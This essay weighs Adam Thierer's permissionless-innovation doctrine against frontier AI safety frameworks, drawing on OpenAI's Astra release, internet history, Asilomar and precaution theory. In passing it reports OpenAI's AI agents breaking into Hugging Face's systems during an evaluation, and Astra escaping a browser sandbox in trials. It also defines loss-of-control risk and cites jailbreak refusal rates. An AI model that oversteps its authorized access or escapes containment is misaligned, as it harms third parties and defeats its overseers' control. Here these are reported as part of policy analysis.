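# Permissionless innovation and the case against AI safety frameworks

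## What permissionless innovation says and what AI safety frameworks do

Permissionless innovation is the doctrine that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. Its advocates use it to argue against rules that require official approval before a product goes on the market. The best-known statement of the doctrine is a 2014 book that policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. An expanded edition followed in 2016.

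AI safety frameworks are newer than permissionless innovation. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write and apply their own. Each framework is a published policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and sets out how it will respond if it finds them, whether by adding safeguards, delaying a release or sometimes halting development. Although the frameworks are company policies, their critics borrow from permissionless innovation, a doctrine about what governments may demand.

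### Thierer's permission question

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, puts the "permission question" at the center of innovation policy: must the creators of a new technology seek approval from public officials before they develop and deploy it? The question does not cover what a company may demand of its own engineers.

Thierer describes two attitudes toward innovation. The first is the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm to individuals, groups, cultural norms or existing laws. This is a strict version of the principle, and milder versions merely allow a government to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. The second attitude, which Thierer holds, is that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be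 permitted by default" unless there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. He argues that people can otherwise deal with problems later, if any develop.

In his preface, Thierer makes several claims in support of this. Policy based on hypothetical worst cases makes innovation rarer, which leaves the public with fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. People learn from experience, including mistakes, and more often than not they find ways to adapt to a technology. A sensible ethical principle or industry best practice does not automatically make a sensible law, and a society that turns every norm into a legal directive reduces its own freedom. Education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law are almost always better than top-down commands, which he mocks as "Mother, May I?" rules. He concludes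 that the default should be "innovation allowed", and that anyone who wants to prevent an experiment in advance should bear the burden of proof.

The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a new technology usually is, because nobody has yet used it at scale, so the choice of default decides many cases in advance. One of Thierer's examples is the genetic testing company 23andMe. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit, and later let it return to the market with only limited test results. Under Thierer's default, the agency would have had to show why customers should not be able to keep buying the full product in the meantime.

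Thierer says that this is "not an absolutist position". He accepts a role for government and says there may be times when "a dose of precautionary policy is necessary", provided that a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it in each case. He also denies that the point is to protect corporate profits or any particular industry. It is less clear how much precaution he would allow, because he gives different standards in different places. In the preface, he requires a compelling case that serious harm will come. In the first chapter, he requires clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Most of the dangers that AI safety frameworks address have not yet materialized, so they can hardly meet that second standard.

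### From a capability test to a release decision

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from before Anthropic's 2026 revisions counted twelve developers with such a policy. The policies differ in their details but work in much the same way.

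OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. To qualify, a capability must create a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This last criterion bears on Thierer's advice to address problems later, because it covers harms for which a later response may not work.

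For each area the company then sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which its obligations change. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. "Critical" means a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, and here the safeguards must cover development too, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In cybersecurity a model can cross the Critical threshold in either of two ways:

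- Without human intervention, it finds and builds working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it devises and carries out a novel cyberattack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, using the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, but it treats the result as a lower bound. A report on the results goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can order deeper tests or find that the model has crossed a threshold. If the group finds that it has, it receives a second report on the planned safeguards and how well they work, and judges whether they "sufficiently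 minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Outside experts may test and advise at OpenAI's request but have no vote.

The Critical threshold in cybersecurity had its first real use in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It was already dealing with a separate incident, in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. After that incident, OpenAI had stopped certain frontier training for two weeks.

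By September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark that requires working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

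OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In one test that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The other layers of protection would still have to catch about one request in twelve, so the finding that the safeguards were sufficient rested on judgment as well as measurement. OpenAI announced the release on September 3 in its *Safety overview* (2026).

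OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, so the threshold did not keep it off the market. The threshold's main effect was that safeguards were in place before customers got access. The written rule called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI wrote stricter controls, paused the work that fell short of them and let the rest continue.

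The framework combines Thierer's two dispositions. Below its thresholds, models are released by default. If the automated test results fall short of their set levels, the advisory group can recommend that no further action be taken. Above the thresholds, the burden of proof is reversed, and a model is not released until someone has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. This is still much less strict than requiring proof that the model will do no harm.

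### The three frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI released Astra under the thresholds in version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025. Those thresholds may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. In its statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a version that covers training as well as deployment.

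Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version listed on the company's website on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17.

All three companies define levels of dangerous capability, test their models for them and tie stronger safeguards to the levels. Some thresholds are nearly the same. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both have one for a model that could help people with only basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. All three companies also make the main judgments themselves. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary for the public, says the company will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s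 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the policy for still relying on internal judgment with little accountability to anyone else.

The commitments are also less rigid than the word "threshold" suggests. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has a similar but narrower clause. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable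 ones, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

### Who imposes the restriction

A restriction on a frontier developer can come from a statute, a promise that a government has brokered, or the company's own policy. In practice, these differ in who can lift the restriction and what happens to a company that ignores it.

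California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and only the legislature can change that duty. The companies have been careful to keep these legal duties separate from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the California act and the European Union's code of practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Voluntary policies can still shape the law, however. GovAI points out that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

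A government-brokered commitment is a promise that companies make to a government though no statute requires it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks for severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards. No court enforces them, but a company that abandons them disappoints a government that may regulate it or buy from it, so calling them "voluntary" is imprecise.

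A company can change a self-imposed policy by its own decision. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A self-imposed restriction can still limit what a company does. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and, under a separate heading, the voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them. Amodei writes that part of the risk from AI depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

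The answer to Thierer's permission question depends on that parenthesis. A developer needs an official's approval if it is required to hold back, but not if it is merely willing to. Thierer counts voluntary self-regulation among the best solutions to complex social problems, and he assumes that industries will have best practices when he warns against turning every one of them into law. By that standard, Anthropic's pause is an ordinary use of the freedom he defends, and OpenAI's thresholds are what he recommends instead of regulation.

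Yet critics also use the language of permissionless innovation against voluntary frameworks. Thierer's recommendation favors these frameworks, but some of his reasons for it support the critics. His claims about worst-case thinking and learning from experience apply no matter who imposes the restriction. OpenAI concedes that its safeguards may have to guard against "harms that have never been realized", which is close to what Thierer tells policymakers not to act on. A company that withholds a model for fear of an attack nobody has yet carried out gives up the same sales, and the same chance to learn from use, as one stopped by a regulator.

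## Where the doctrine came from: internet and biotechnology policy

Thierer's case for permissionless innovation is largely historical. He argues that US officials regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s and a world-leading industry followed, while Europe chose caution and fell behind. Biotechnology fits this story less neatly because the scientists doing the work were the first to call for restraint.

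### Opening the internet to business

The US Defense Department owned ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, and kept commercial traffic off it. Thierer quotes a 1982 warning to MIT students that sending email over the network for profit was "both anti-social and illegal". The warning probably comes from Stacy's *Getting Started Computing at the AI Lab* (1982), an orientation paper for newcomers to one laboratory. Thierer uses the ban to illustrate opportunity cost, the benefits people give up by choosing one course over another. He thinks the officials meant well but could not imagine what businesses would do with the network, so nobody saw the size of the loss until the ban ended.

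The ban differed from the rules Thierer opposes elsewhere because the government was setting terms of use for a network it owned and paid for. It did not stop anyone from building another network, and companies such as CompuServe sold their own online services throughout the 1980s. The National Science Foundation set similar terms for its own network, NSFNET, which took over from ARPANET. As late as June 1992, the acceptable use policy of NSFNET (1992) allowed research and education traffic, including open research by companies, and prohibited other uses.

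By then officials had been making exceptions for several years. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, got federal permission in 1988 to connect a commercial email service, MCI Mail, and made the link the next summer, as he recalled in the mailing-list thread *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* (2015). Stephen Wolff, who ran networking at the foundation, justified such links by saying they let researchers reach more people. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), he also expected commercial traffic to attract the private investment that academic users would need in the long run. In 1992 Congress authorized wider uses of the network, and in 1995 the foundation retired its backbone and left the traffic to private carriers. Much of this opening came before Clinton took office, though Thierer credits the Clinton administration with the decision to open the network.

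Section 230, which Congress passed as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, dealt with liability rather than approval. The provision (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code) bars courts from treating a company that hosts other people's words as their publisher. A website could therefore carry millions of posts without checking each one for libel. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without it. But the immunity fits poorly with the rest of his doctrine. He wants society to deal with harms after they occur, above all through the courts and the common law, and Section 230 removed one way for courts to do that.

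Congress also intended Section 230, one of the founding laws of light-touch internet policy, to encourage companies to set their own restrictions on content. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it screened its users' posts. This put companies that screened posts at greater risk of liability than those that did not. Section 230 reversed this by protecting "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict objectionable material.

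In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which held that the private sector should lead and that governments should encourage self-regulation, avoid undue restrictions and refrain from new taxes on internet commerce. It added that governments should not assume that rules written for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet. The framework created no legal rights, but the president directed departments and agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

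The White House still called for legal protection of copyright and privacy, measures against fraud, and a uniform commercial code for online contracts, because many businesses were wary of the internet while the law remained unsettled. Electronic payments were then very new, and it preferred to monitor experiments case by case, but added that markets and self-regulation might not be enough in the long run. Thierer is right that the framework was market-oriented, but the White House counted predictable law among the things a market needs.

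### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on splicing DNA from animal viruses into material that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

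About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that rose with the estimated risk. These included physical safeguards, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They considered a few experiments too dangerous to attempt with any containment then available. Modern AI safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds follow much the same logic.

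Not everyone agreed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without new rules, and Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law. The restraint was also partly self-interested. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, and many participants expected Congress to step in if they did not act.

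Lederberg's fear partly came true. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for every institution that took its money for this work. Some experiments now needed clearance from the NIH itself. The 1974 moratorium passes Thierer's permission test, because the scientists asked no official for approval and no official stopped them, but within two years it had led to a permission system. The guidelines also hampered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory in England. Genentech, a young company that used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover, got bacteria to make human insulin first.

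But Congress passed none of the several bills on the research that it considered in 1977, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within about three years, as experiments turned up no sign of the feared hazards. It later exempted most of the work. Opponents of precaution can call the episode a false alarm, while supporters can reply that a short pause did little harm and kept the public's trust when some cities were considering banning the research. Neither side can know what would have happened without the pause. The episode does show that a profession can voluntarily pause work that looks dangerous and later resume it, at least where most of the people involved know one another and share a funder.

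### Engineered crops in the United States and Europe

By the 1980s companies wanted to take engineered organisms out of the laboratory. In 1986 the Reagan White House responded with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and agencies instead of creating new ones. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture would regulate plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides. The guiding idea was that officials should judge a product by its characteristics and use, not by the method that produced it.

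US biotechnology policy still fell short of permissionless innovation. From 1987, the Department of Agriculture required permits for field trials of many engineered plants. The Food and Drug Administration came closer in 1992, when it decided that most foods from engineered crops needed no special approval before sale and that developers could consult it voluntarily.

The European Community instead regulated the method itself. A 1990 directive required prior consent for any release of an engineered organism. Approvals of new engineered crops stopped in 1998, and the next year several governments declared that they would block any more. A new directive in 2001 named the precautionary principle as a basis for the rules. The freeze lasted until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay.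 Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. European farmers have grown few engineered crops besides one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, although they feed their animals imported engineered soy.

Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, applies the American idea to AI, telling Congress to regulate the outputs and outcomes of algorithmic systems and leave their inputs alone. On this view, a law about frontier models makes the European mistake of singling out a technology. The analogy would hold for a rule that applied to every model trained with a certain amount of computing power, since such a rule would resemble one about gene splicing. But the ability to break into a well-protected network is a characteristic of the product, and regulators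 were supposed to examine product characteristics under the 1986 framework.

### From the proactionary principle to a federal bill

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who wants people to use technology to extend human abilities, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a direct response to the precautionary principle. More holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Anyone considering a restriction should therefore judge the risks by the available science rather than by popular fear, count lost opportunities as well as avoided harms, and choose measures in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. He too puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict. Thierer's permission question is about officials, but a company could use most of More's advice to decide whether to withhold its own product, and might conclude that it should.

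Thierer came to the subject from telecommunications and media policy. He had worked at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Progress & Freedom Foundation before he wrote his 2014 book at Mercatus. Its main purpose was to apply the internet's rules to physical technologies such as drones, driverless cars and genetic tests. In the 2016 edition he added the comparison with Europe and a section on "global innovation arbitrage", meaning that innovators move to whichever country treats them best. For example, British regulators let 23andMe sell its health test while American regulators were still restricting it. Another Mercatus scholar soon extended the idea beyond technology. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, she asked why people should not have permissionless employment and consumption too, and attacked the licensing of hair-braiders.

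Thierer's earlier books had urged officials to grant people the freedom to innovate. In his 2020 book, *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, he also defended innovators who do not wait for that freedom and use new technology to get around rules they consider outdated, partly on the ground that this pushes governments to reform.

Thierer began writing about AI before most of the public had heard of language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a 2017 Mercatus paper, he and two co-authors recommended permissionless innovation for AI in almost the same words as the 2014 book. By 2023 he had moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. That spring an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thierer (2023) responded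 in *On Pausing AI* by recommending a discussion between two AI scientists, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. He stressed their argument that even a voluntary pause would be bad policy and that one imposed by a government would be worse.

In a May 2024 article for the R Street Institute, he asked Congress for a "learning period" moratorium that would block new AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and would preempt confusing state and local rules. Policymakers would use the time to find out which problems needed new law. Existing law on discrimination and consumer protection would still apply. His precedents included the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which bars states from singling out online commerce for special taxes, and a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

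In his April 2025 comments to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer said a moratorium should at least stop states from regulating "the underlying power or capabilities" of frontier models. He cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed the year before, as an example of such regulation. Six weeks later, the committee voted 29 to 24 to approve a moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*.

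Thierer supplied the idea, but it is not clear whether he helped write the text. A news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *A bid to bar states from regulating AI is getting pushback* credits him with first proposing the learning period. IAPP's *Policy analysis US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* notes that the committee's reasoning echoed an article he had written with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains an important difference between the House version and his 2024 plan. The 2024 plan would have limited government at every level. The version the House passed would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that single out AI, but left Congress and federal agencies free to regulate it, so it was as much about which government should regulate AI as about whether any should.

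Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the provision, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. A compromise that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws fell apart. Microsoft, Meta and the White House's technology advisers had backed the provision, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

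The fight continues, and no statute has passed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants stronger state laws to survive, and that Democrats will control the House from January.

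A moratorium like the one the House passed would not have affected developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI could have kept or dropped its capability thresholds. But California probably could not have enforced SB 53, the law it passed later in 2025 to make those frameworks binding.

### Did policy give the United States its lead?

Thierer's argument relies heavily on a comparison with Europe. In the 2016 edition he reports that 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and none were European. Apple, Google and Facebook were each worth more than all of Europe's "unicorns" (technology firms valued at over $1 billion) put together. He blames the gap on the European Union's restrictive data rules, which began with a 1995 directive, and on a culture that stigmatizes business failure.

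Thierer (2022), in *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It*, writes that a tolerance for disruption "helps explain" American success. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, makes a stronger claim, telling a House subcommittee that Europe "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". The earlier claim is much easier to defend because the United States and Europe differed in many other ways.

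Public money is one possible explanation for the success of American internet companies. The US government paid for ARPANET and NSFNET, and the 1997 framework acknowledged that it had helped to finance the early internet. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that public funding lay behind many of the technologies that American companies later sold. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Europe funded research as well. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva, but Americans built most of the big companies that used it.

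Those companies could also raise capital more easily. In 1979 US regulators clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital, and a large industry grew up to fund young firms that had no profits and little collateral for a bank loan. Thierer notes that investors' money "overwhelmingly flocks to US shores" and attributes this to good innovation policy. The investment is probably both a result of that policy and a cause of the US lead.

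Market size is another possible explanation for Europe's lag. An American start-up could reach a few hundred million people who mostly shared a language, a currency and a body of commercial law, while a European one faced a new language, tax system and set of consumer rules at almost every border. That made it harder to grow early, which matters a great deal for services that become more useful as more people join them. If this is what held Europe back, the remedy would be a single set of rules, which need not be light. That would support Thierer's complaint about a patchwork of state laws better than it would support permissionless innovation.

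His own list of companies also counts against his argument, because the four that were not American were Chinese and grew up under censorship, licensing requirements and barriers to foreign rivals. A big protected market was evidently enough to produce internet giants, even with little freedom to act without official permission. The timing also weakens his argument, since IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Apple were already leading their industries before Congress passed Section 230 or Europe adopted its data directive.

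Studies of a single rule are more informative than a comparison of two continents. A 2022 paper by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones appeared. This is good evidence that a broad compliance rule can suppress new products, as Thierer says. But it doesn't show how many of the lost apps were worth having, and it can't explain the gap between the continents, which opened decades earlier.

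Engineered crops give his side a stronger case than the internet does, because venture capital and market size aren't needed to explain the difference between America and Europe. Companies offered the same seeds on both continents, but American farmers planted them widely while European governments refused to approve them. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because so many Europeans rejected the technology.

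None of this evidence is directly about restrictions that companies choose for themselves. Thierer compares places with strict laws to places with lenient ones, and American platforms removed plenty of material under their own rules throughout the years they pulled ahead.

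## Who must prove what: the default rule and its exception for catastrophe

We can't know from history whether the next technology will be dangerous, so it matters a great deal who has to prove what in the meantime. The US Food and Drug Administration applies opposite rules to drugs and dietary supplements. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1994 law, a supplement maker can usually sell its product without approval, and the agency must show that the product is unsafe before removing it. In 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, the agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant taken for weight loss, but it did not ban ephedra until 2004.

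The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose each side has to show its case is at least 75% likely to be right, and the evidence puts the chance that a product is dangerous at 40%. Critics cannot prove danger and the maker cannot prove safety, so the default rule determines the outcome. The same is true of any figure between 25% and 75%. If the standard were "more likely than not", the default would only break ties. The results of Thierer's doctrine therefore depend heavily on his demand for clear evidence of harm, as well as on his choice of who must supply it.

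OpenAI followed nearly the reverse rule in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, when lawmakers restricted pollution they suspected of killing forests before scientists had settled the cause. Later versions differ greatly in what they demand. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This weak version leaves room to weigh costs, and people who want a restriction usually still have to make the case for it.

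In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the precautionary principle. They held that when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. Their version sets no minimum for how serious the harm must be and does not mention cost. Thierer's definition of the principle is closer to the Wingspread version than to the Rio one, which makes it easier for him to criticize.

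In 2002, the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted versions of the precautionary principle into four types. Under the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation, and another adds a margin of safety. A stricter type requires the best available technology for reducing the risk, unless the activity's proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity until the proponent shows this. OpenAI's rule for models above its thresholds is stricter than requiring the best available technology, because even the best safeguards might not satisfy it, but milder than a prohibition.

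### Can a principle forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it is paralyzing because every option, including regulating and doing nothing, might cause harm, so the principle forbids them all. A government that bans nuclear power for fear of an accident may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. A regulator that holds back a drug until it is certain the drug is safe may let patients die without treatment. Sunstein thought the principle only seems to give guidance because people notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

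Thierer quotes Sunstein's point with approval, and Astra shows why it matters for AI. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help attackers break in, but it can also help defenders fix the flaws first, so a company that followed the strong principle could neither release the model nor withhold it. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra safety checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive work.

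Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a proportionate version of the principle avoids the problem. His version has three adjustable parts: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. To be proportionate, the precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle would not forbid it, and efficient, meaning that it is the least burdensome of the consistent options. If a version forbids everything, its user should require more serious harm or better evidence until it favors some course of action.

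The rule "avoid anything that could, by a known mechanism, lead to thousands of deaths" might rule out both releasing Astra without restrictions and withholding it altogether. It might still permit OpenAI's staged release, in which a program called Daybreak Blue was to widen access for defenders after the first testers. Steel's reply works best when an intermediate option like this exists. It keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

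### Thierer's exception

Sunstein still supported precaution against the very worst risks, particularly those to which nobody can assign a probability, and proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for them. Thierer uses the same phrase for the exception to his own default. He allows that some dangers may be so catastrophic that trial and error cannot continue, and gives uranium and bazookas as obvious examples of things governments restrict.

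According to a table in Thierer's book, a harm might justify precaution if it is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Harms that are improbable, psychic, distant, reversible or trivial generally do not. Even when a harm passes these tests, officials should weigh the benefits of a rule against its costs, ask whether they can enforce it at a reasonable cost, look for new dangers it would create, and consider remedies other than regulation. Thierer expects that doing nothing will often be the best solution.

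He never makes clear whether a harm needs all five properties. The sentence that introduces the table leaves out probability and lists the other four as if all were required. A few pages later he writes of "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes", which suggests that one might be enough. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, again uses "or" when restating the list, and adds direct threats to life and limb.

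All of this concerns government. Thierer says in the same chapter that precaution "may be far more wise" when individuals, families or businesses undertake it themselves, and that a measure that makes sense for one organization may work less well as a law for everyone. So a developer does not have to pass his tests before holding back its own model. The tests are still useful for checking whether its thresholds are justified, and a government would have to pass them to make those thresholds compulsory.

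### The five tests on the evidence of 2026

The three dangers to check are cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Capability thresholds measure what a model can do, but Thierer's tests are about the harm that would result, so a high capability score is only part of the evidence.

The most striking score came on December 1 from Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-protected company network. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had spent five months building it. Earlier simulations included a deliberate weak path, but this one did not. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest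 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold.

The test conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose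 from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

Of the three, cyberattack has the strongest case for being probable. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin reported that by late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. But the agency said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and it attributed their falling costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. More AI-assisted crime is therefore highly probable, but an attack that meets OpenAI's definition of severe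 harm may not be.

Past experience makes a biological attack look less likely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, and it is not known to have killed anyone with either. A capable model might have helped the cult with the steps it failed at, which is the reason for the threshold, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that.

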